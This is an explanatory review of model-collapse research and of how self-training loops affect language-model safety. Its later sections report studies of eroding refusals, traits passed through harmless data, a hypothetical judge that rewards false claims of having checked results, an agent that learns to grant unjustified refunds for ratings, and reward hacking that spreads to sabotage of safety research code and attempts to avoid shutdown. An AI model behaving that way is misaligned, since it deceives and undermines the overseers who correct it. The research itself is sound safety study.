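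Text can be modeled as draws from a long list of possible items, many of them very rare. An item that should turn up once per sample on average is missing from about 37% of samples. If the next model copies the frequencies it sees, a missing item can never come back, so rare items disappear first. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the number of model generations until only one item is left is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. They estimate that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare items can still be lost much earlier, because an item expected once in a quadrillion-token sample is as likely to be missing as an item expected once in a thousand-token sample. Real language models also give some probability to sentences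 they have never seen, which this simple model leaves out.

### The experiment that made the idea famous

Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention with a 2024 paper in *Nature*, a first version of which appeared in 2023. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model wrote a new dataset, the next generation trained on it, and so on. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025), which reused the procedure, the model reads 128 tokens of the original articles and writes the next 128 with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation.

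The researchers measured each generation's perplexity, or how badly it predicted a text, on real articles. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, who worked from the 2023 version, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. Later generations also produced text that the first model would never have produced.

Two features of the design probably made the decline worse. Beam search favours likely text, so it narrows the data even before any sampling error. Each generation also trained only on the output of the one before, except in one variant that kept 10% of the original data and replaced the rest with generated text.

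### Replacing the data or adding to it

Older data remains available after developers train a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two approaches: replacing the training data at each generation, and accumulating it, so that each generation trains on the original data plus all the text generated by earlier models. They trained small language models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation when data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. This held for every model size and both sampling temperatures they tested.

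The accumulated dataset was also larger, which could have explained the result. In a control, the researchers replaced the first dataset with generated text but let that text grow to the size of the accumulated dataset. The models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" data in these experiments, so the comparison shows the value of keeping the first dataset even when models wrote it.

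Linear regression gives an exact version of the result. Each generation fits a rule with $d$ inputs to $T$ new examples per generation, whose labels come from the previous rule plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With replacement, every generation adds a full dose of noise, and the error after $n$ generations is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

With accumulation, the data from generation $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the training set when it arrives. Its noise shifts the rule by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error, so the total is

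$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's error. The middle column is the control, in which the dataset grows but is fully generated, and the terms shrink as $1/i$.

| Generation | Replace | Replace, with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
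| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Even with accumulation, the error can end up 64% higher than after training once on the original data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model can be worse than one trained purely on real data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on face images, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

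Schaeffer, who also worked on those experiments, and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from differing definitions of model collapse. They found eight in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare data. For example, one team found that the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same figure as evidence against collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that models trained on growing mixtures of real and generated data won't fail catastrophically. They do expect some rare data to disappear, but say that nobody knows how much or how quickly.

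### Why a small share can still hurt

In Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, the question is whether adding more data keeps reducing the error when a fixed share of it is generated. They also use regression, but assume that generated examples follow a slightly different rule from real ones. Write $w$ for the real rule, $w + \delta$ for the generated one and $p$ for the generated share. With unlimited data and independent, standardised inputs, the best fit to the mixture is $w + p\,\delta$, which leaves a squared error of

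$$p^2\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

This error remains however much data the model gets. With real data only, the error is about $\sigma^2 d/n$ for $n$ examples, which falls towards zero as $n$ grows. If $d$ is 1,000 inputs and both $\sigma^2$ and $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ are 1, real data alone gives an error of 0.001 with a million examples, 0.0001 with ten million and 0.00001 with a hundred million. A generated share of 1% adds 0.0001 in every case, which is a small part of the total error at a million examples but most of it at a hundred million.

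Dohmatob and colleagues give 1% as an example of a share of generated data large enough to stop progress, and *Context Collapse* (2026) quotes the figure as 0.1%. In the theorem, any fixed share leaves some error behind, so the percentage only affects how soon a developer would notice. "Collapse" here means that more data stops helping, which is much milder than a model becoming useless. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that poor generated data generally harms larger models more, although the trend can reverse once models are very large relative to their data.

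The two regression results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows, for the normal distribution, that it matters a great deal whether the generator's error shrinks over time. In each generation, Turgeman and Tirer add a batch that mixes fresh real numbers with generated ones, without labels to tell them apart, and refit the distribution to everything collected so far.

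| | Real data after the start | Error in the generated data | Test for collapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | None | Diluted as data accumulates | Error grows without limit | No collapse |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | A fixed share of a growing dataset | Stays the same | More data stops helping | Collapse |
| Turgeman and Tirer | Some in each batch | Shrinks as the model improves | Error doesn't go to zero | Depends on the supply of real data |

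Let $1-\alpha_t$ be the real share of batch $t$, and let $w_t$ be that batch's share of all the data collected so far. The fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,w_t = \infty.$$

If all the batches are the same size, $w_t$ is roughly $1/t$. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without bound, so any fixed share of real data is enough, even 0.1%. The share can even shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly, for example as $1/\log t$, but not as fast as $1/\sqrt t$.

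But convergence can be extremely slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the mean falls at the same rate as with real data alone. If 90% is generated, the recursion implies that the squared error falls roughly as $t^{-0.2}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many batches, compared with ten times as many for real data. It is therefore still worth identifying and removing generated data.

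Turgeman and Tirer also prove that accumulation limits the loss of variance even when no new real data arrives. The expected variance never drops by more than a fraction $2/n$, where $n$ is the size of the first real sample. With $n = 100$, the loss is at most 2%, compared with 63% after 100 generations of replacement.

The model in this proof can represent the true distribution exactly, so more real data eventually removes all its errors. A language model probably has some systematic errors that more data doesn't fix, and these would behave more like the fixed mismatch that Dohmatob and colleagues assume.

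### Larger language models trained on their own text

Most of these experiments used toy models, but Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, started with OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, whose pretraining data is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. The table shows the runs in which it wrote without a prompt. The score is an average over six tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

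| | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| Round 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
| Round 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
| Round 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |

Starting each text with 3 or 64 tokens of real data gave similar declines. Filtering the text by perplexity brought the 7B model's first-round score back to 59.9 at best, its score before training.

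Training with the same settings on a billion tokens of real text raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3, so the training settings alone don't explain the decline. The generated text also seems to have got worse. In comparisons with samples from the original corpus, GPT-4o chose the smaller model's text 10.8% of the time in the first round and 1.4% in the third. The variety of the texts, measured by how similar they were in meaning, had no consistent relation to the scores.

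Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent to naive self-training, and that loops improve only because of the pipelines people designed for them. The claim about pipelines agrees with the zero-gradient argument, since those pipelines select or weight the data. The claim about collapse is a strong one to base on losses of one to two points over three rounds. The paper reports scores of both 59.5 and 59.7 for the same first-round condition, so some of the differences between settings are probably noise, but nearly every setting declines slowly.

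### Several models learning from one another

The web contains text from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models and sources of real data as points, with an arrow from one point to another whenever the second trains on data from the first. Sources of real data and models that have stopped training have no incoming arrows. For regression and a broad class of similar methods, Wu, Zhou and Su prove that a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that cannot be reached from any of these points by following the arrows.

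In one example, a model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does a second model that trains on the first model's output and a stable source. One good source therefore doesn't protect a model from a bad one. The theorem covers models that replace their data in every round, so the result might be weaker for models that accumulate data.

Hodel and West tested groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models. They divided Wikitext-2 data among the models in each group, then pooled what the models wrote, shuffled it and shared it out again for the next round. The total amount of data was the same for every group. A single model did best at first because it saw all the data, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Groups of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, groups of four did best. Single models collapsed more severely when they were larger.

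The researchers suggest that models with different errors can correct one another. This is plausible, but the models differed only in which part of one small dataset they were first trained on, and they mostly generated text without random sampling. Commercial models train on much of the same web data, so using many of them may provide less variety than expected.

### What developers do with a model's own output

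According to The Decoder's *AI data isn't destroying AI models after all, researchers say*, the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, improved when they trained on data from the 405-billion-weight version. The largest version didn't benefit from training on its own data, and doing so could even make it worse.

Meta's remedy was "execution feedback". The model wrote programming tasks and solutions, and software checked the solutions by analysing the code and running tests. The model then revised the solutions that failed, and only correct ones entered the training data. The smaller models could improve without this step because they learned from a stronger model's text.

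DeepSeek's 2025 R1 pipeline likewise filters the model's own answers before fine-tuning on them. Its pretraining data also accidentally included answers from OpenAI's models, which may well have helped, since they probably came from a stronger model. Measuring only how much of a dataset is generated doesn't distinguish a stronger model's text from the model's own.

Distillation, the deliberate training of a model on a stronger model's output, is now common. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that the major companies routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the output of their largest ones, and that Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly distilling its models. Distillation can bring a weaker model closer to the best one, but it can't supply data for the best one, which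 has no stronger teacher.

### Could a shortage of checkable data slow AI progress?

Some researchers expect AI systems to automate AI research and then improve very quickly, within a year or less. Transformer describes a dispute over whether there would be enough data for this. Training data is easy to generate for mathematics and code, because a model can write endless problems and keep only the ones whose answers pass a check. Sceptics argue that most of the work of AI researchers and other experts can't be checked this way.

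Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, points to skills such as choosing which experiments to run, operating huge computing clusters and making chips. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has run. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months, the first attempt would fail, and developers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He expects such delays to stretch the process over several more years but not to stop it.

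Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. He says the work depends on scarce experts, such as people skilled at attacking AI systems, and that rushing it produces "slop". His company sells this expertise, but he also has direct experience of how hard it is to replace. Sceptics say generated data doesn't solve the problem either, because current models don't understand messy real-world settings well enough to simulate them.

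Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, replies that people learn from far less data. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. If automated researchers found a learning method that efficient, a model could learn mostly in digital environments and need only a little real-world data to confirm that the method works outside them. He also expects money to help, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

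Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, support part of the sceptics' case. They argue that once models can easily produce candidate improvements, progress depends on deciding which ones are real, which requires a check independent of the model. But they don't think the check has to come from people. An automated system could read instruments, run experiments or submit its ideas to independent verifiers.

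Reed's argument seems stronger for the near term, because Davidson's depends on a learning method that nobody has yet demonstrated. The main uncertainty is how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Absolute Zero's models got better at mathematics after training only on programs, which is some evidence of transfer. But a program can check answers in both subjects, which is mostly not true of running a chip factory.

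## What self-training does to a model's safety

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests before they train it further. A self-training loop then changes the same weights, and it typically rewards only performance on the task, such as predicting a program's output. The loop can therefore weaken the model's refusals without affecting the reward.

### Refusals before and after Absolute Zero

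*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares the published Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench are collections of harmful requests, and the table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated safe. RedCode-Gen consists of requests for malicious software, and its column gives the share that the tested model refused.

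| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

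All 14 safety scores fell. The smallest HarmBench drop is only 18 requests out of 400, but SALAD-Bench has about 21,000 requests, so chance can't explain the drops there. When the researchers repeated the training on the two smaller models and tested them every ten steps, the share of safe answers fell gradually over 200 steps.

The Base models were not very safe to begin with, because they had no instruction training. Some of their answers may have been rated safe only because they were useless, so part of the drop in safety may come from the models getting better at answering. The RedCode-Gen result is harder to explain this way, since the Coder models went from refusing about a third of requests to refusing almost none. But the test counts any code as a failure to refuse, so the result doesn't show that the malware would have worked.

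The puzzles and solutions contained nothing harmful. To look for a cause, the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to train the starting model on the correctly solved puzzles from the 7-billion-weight Coder model's run. Its HarmBench score fell to 52.3%, compared with 63.5% after self-play. They suggest that the pressure to optimise the task is the main cause. The result also suggests that self-play isn't especially damaging, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmless data lowered the score further. This agrees with earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals.

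Practice at carrying out tasks may be enough to make a model more compliant. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents learning from harmless past tasks became less safe, and that records of carrying out tasks were a key cause. An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. In experiments by Shao, Ren and colleagues, the refusal rate of a coding agent built on a Qwen model with 480 billion weights fell from 99.4% to 54.4% on RedCode-Gen after the agent read a summary of strategies from its own earlier work.

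### Larger losses in models that start out safe

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three small instruction-tuned models that refused nearly every harmful request. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, a GRPO-based loop for mathematical reasoning, then measured refusals on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The table gives the EVOL-RL results.

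| Model | Before | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Absolute Zero produced similar losses, most of them early, with 15 to 20 points gone within 200 steps. In a 5,000-step run, Gemma-2-2B lost about 23 points in the first 500 steps and 14 more in the next 4,500, ending at 61.2%.

These losses are several times larger than the HarmBench losses in the earlier study, probably because these models started out safer. Both studies found that safety declined, though they cover only small and medium-sized open models. The second study's final score for a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, 69.85%, is identical to Qwen3-4B's and may be a copying error.

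### The Absolute Zero trace

Zhao and colleagues reported a different kind of warning sign in the Absolute Zero paper. Their Llama-3.1-8B model occasionally wrote worrying reasoning. In one example from its work as proposer, the model described the aim of its puzzle as outsmarting groups of intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and took it as a reason for more work on safety during such training.

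One passage is very weak evidence that the loop changed the model. The prompt asked for a puzzle that would be hard to solve, and the model had read plenty of boastful text of this kind in pretraining. The reward depended on how often the solver succeeded, not on what the proposer wrote about people. Showing that the loop had an effect would require counting how often such remarks appear before and after training. A change in what the model does, such as the drop in refusals, is much better evidence.

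### Traits that pass through harmless data

A model can also pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. A prompt tells the teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
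3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tuning trains a student on the rest, without the prompt about cats.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Misalignment can pass the same way, according to work that *Subliminal Steering* (2026) summarises. A filter for harmful content would find nothing to remove from the training data.

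The usual explanation depends on a shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the teacher's weights as $\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\Delta$ is the direction of the change that gave the teacher its trait, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of that change. If training moves a student from $\theta_0$ by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

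$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta^\top\Delta.$$

A small enough update therefore brings the student closer to the teacher whenever $\delta^\top\Delta$ is positive. To see why it tends to be positive, let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the model's outputs for the training prompts. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. One step of size $\eta$ towards matching them, with squared error as the loss, is $\delta = \eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$, which gives

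$$\delta^\top\Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

This holds whatever the prompts are about. It requires both models to have the same $J$, which they do because they started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent random weights.

Later studies disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the prompt. In one setting, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that base models can pass on a preference without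 LoRA, even when teacher and student have different starting weights and architectures. *Subliminal Steering* cites a finding that the effect appears at every size of LoRA add-on once the training settings suit that size. The effect seems real but sensitive to the setup, and a shared starting point probably makes it more likely but is not required.

Self-training meets this condition automatically, because every teacher is an earlier version of the student or a copy with the same ancestor. If each round continues from the current weights, the student starts out identical to the teacher, so it already has the teacher's traits, and filtering for correct answers won't necessarily remove them. STaR instead returns to the original model each round. A bad trait that developed in the previous round can still pass to the student, because the student trains on text from a teacher that has the trait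 and shares its starting weights, which is the setup for subliminal learning.

Nobody has established how a model's traits change over many rounds of self-training. The standard experiment passes a trait only once, from one teacher model to one student. If each new student kept 60% of the strength of its teacher's trait, only 8% would be left after five rounds. A trait could therefore fade on its own unless the reward favours it, in which case it could grow.

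### How a flawed reward spreads

Suppose a judge slightly overrates answers in which the model falsely claims to have checked a result. At first 1% of the model's answers contain such a claim, and each round of training multiplies the odds of one by 1.5. The share reaches 7% after five rounds, 37% after ten and 82% after fifteen. Someone who read a hundred answers in an early round would probably not notice a problem.

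If the model judges its own outputs, the multiplier can grow too, because training that makes the model write false claims more often may also make it rate them more highly. Chen, Wang and Qu argue that most of the safety risk comes from loops like this, which change their own evaluators without human review. A fixed judge keeps the multiplier from growing, but the false claims still spread.

A single rewarded event can also start the problem. Shao, Ren and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that kept a memory of past conversations and ratings. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. Its behaviour on test queries, stable until then, abruptly got much worse as it began offering refunds to earn good ratings.

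Learning to cheat on one kind of task can change how a model behaves on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments where the cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. It tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12% of the time when asked to work on it. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts improved its behaviour in conversation but not in longer tasks with tools.

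*School of Reward Hacks*, another 2025 paper, found a similar spread from much milder training. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about a thousand responses that gamed the scoring of harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. The model then gave harmful advice in some unrelated conversations and tried to avoid being shut down in others.

Neither experiment was a self-training loop in which the model wrote its own problems, and the Anthropic researchers told their model about the cheats in advance. But many self-training loops produce reward hacking, including the majority-vote runs in which a model gave the same answer to everything. How far reward hacking spreads to other misbehaviour may depend on what cheating implies about the model's role. When the Anthropic researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour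 disappeared.

### Countermeasures

The most obvious repair is more safety training. After the 7-billion-weight Base model had finished Absolute Zero, Shao, Ren and colleagues ran DPO on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.8%, compared with 64.0% before the loop. They consider this insufficient, but the remaining gap is only five requests out of 400, too few to tell a partial repair from a full one. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, giving agents examples of refusals as they learned also made them safer, but it made them refuse too many harmless requests.

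Liu, Fu and Ho tested penalising unsafe answers during the loop with Beaver-Cost, a fixed external safety reward model. Refusals fell less than they did without it, but the model's abilities also improved less.

One proposed method works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. A separately trained network breaks that activity into many features, and the method picks out the 1% to 2% that contribute most to refusals. In Llama, switching these features off cut the refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while switching off the same number of random features had no consistent effect. The self-training loop then adds a penalty whenever training changes how strongly the selected features respond to a set of reference prompts.

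With the penalty, all three models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests, and their ability rose about as much as without it. After 5,000 steps, Gemma-2-2B refused 95.8% of harmful requests with the penalty and 61.2% without it, while its ability scores were 45.4% and 45.8%. This is the best result among the remedies tested, but the setting that Liu, Fu and Ho recommend may make the model refuse up to 18% of harmless requests. The method also protects only the behaviour that someone chose to look for at the start.

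Developers can also test each new version and return to the previous one if it fails. Shao, Ren and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. Losses as large as those in AdvBench refusals would be easy to catch, because a drop of 15 points within 200 steps means the model refuses about 78 fewer of the 520 requests. Subtler traits are harder to catch. For example, the wolf preference nearly vanished when the system prompt changed, so a test with the wrong prompt could miss a trait that users would encounter.

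In a September 2026 statement, OpenAI tied continuing long training runs to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case for a self-training loop would have to cover later versions of the model as well as the one people have tested.

### Where safety held or improved

Shao, Ren and colleagues also tested SEAgent, a computer-use agent that trains on increasingly difficult tasks generated by another part of the system. Its rate of unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall, and from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites. The rate stayed at zero on social media tasks and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out automated programs). These two exceptions are weak evidence that such training can be harmless, because the test had 140 tasks across ten categories and the results for single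 categories are noisy.

The stronger contrary evidence comes from loops whose reward includes safety. Self-RedTeam cut harmful answers by about half through attacker-defender self-play, and Constitutional AI used a model's criticism of its own answers to make it less harmful. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) adds a memory of past low-reward attempts to self-play and reuses them in training, so that the model practises again on attacks that once worked. These loops use the model's own data for safety training, and refusals improve because answering a harmful request lowers the reward.
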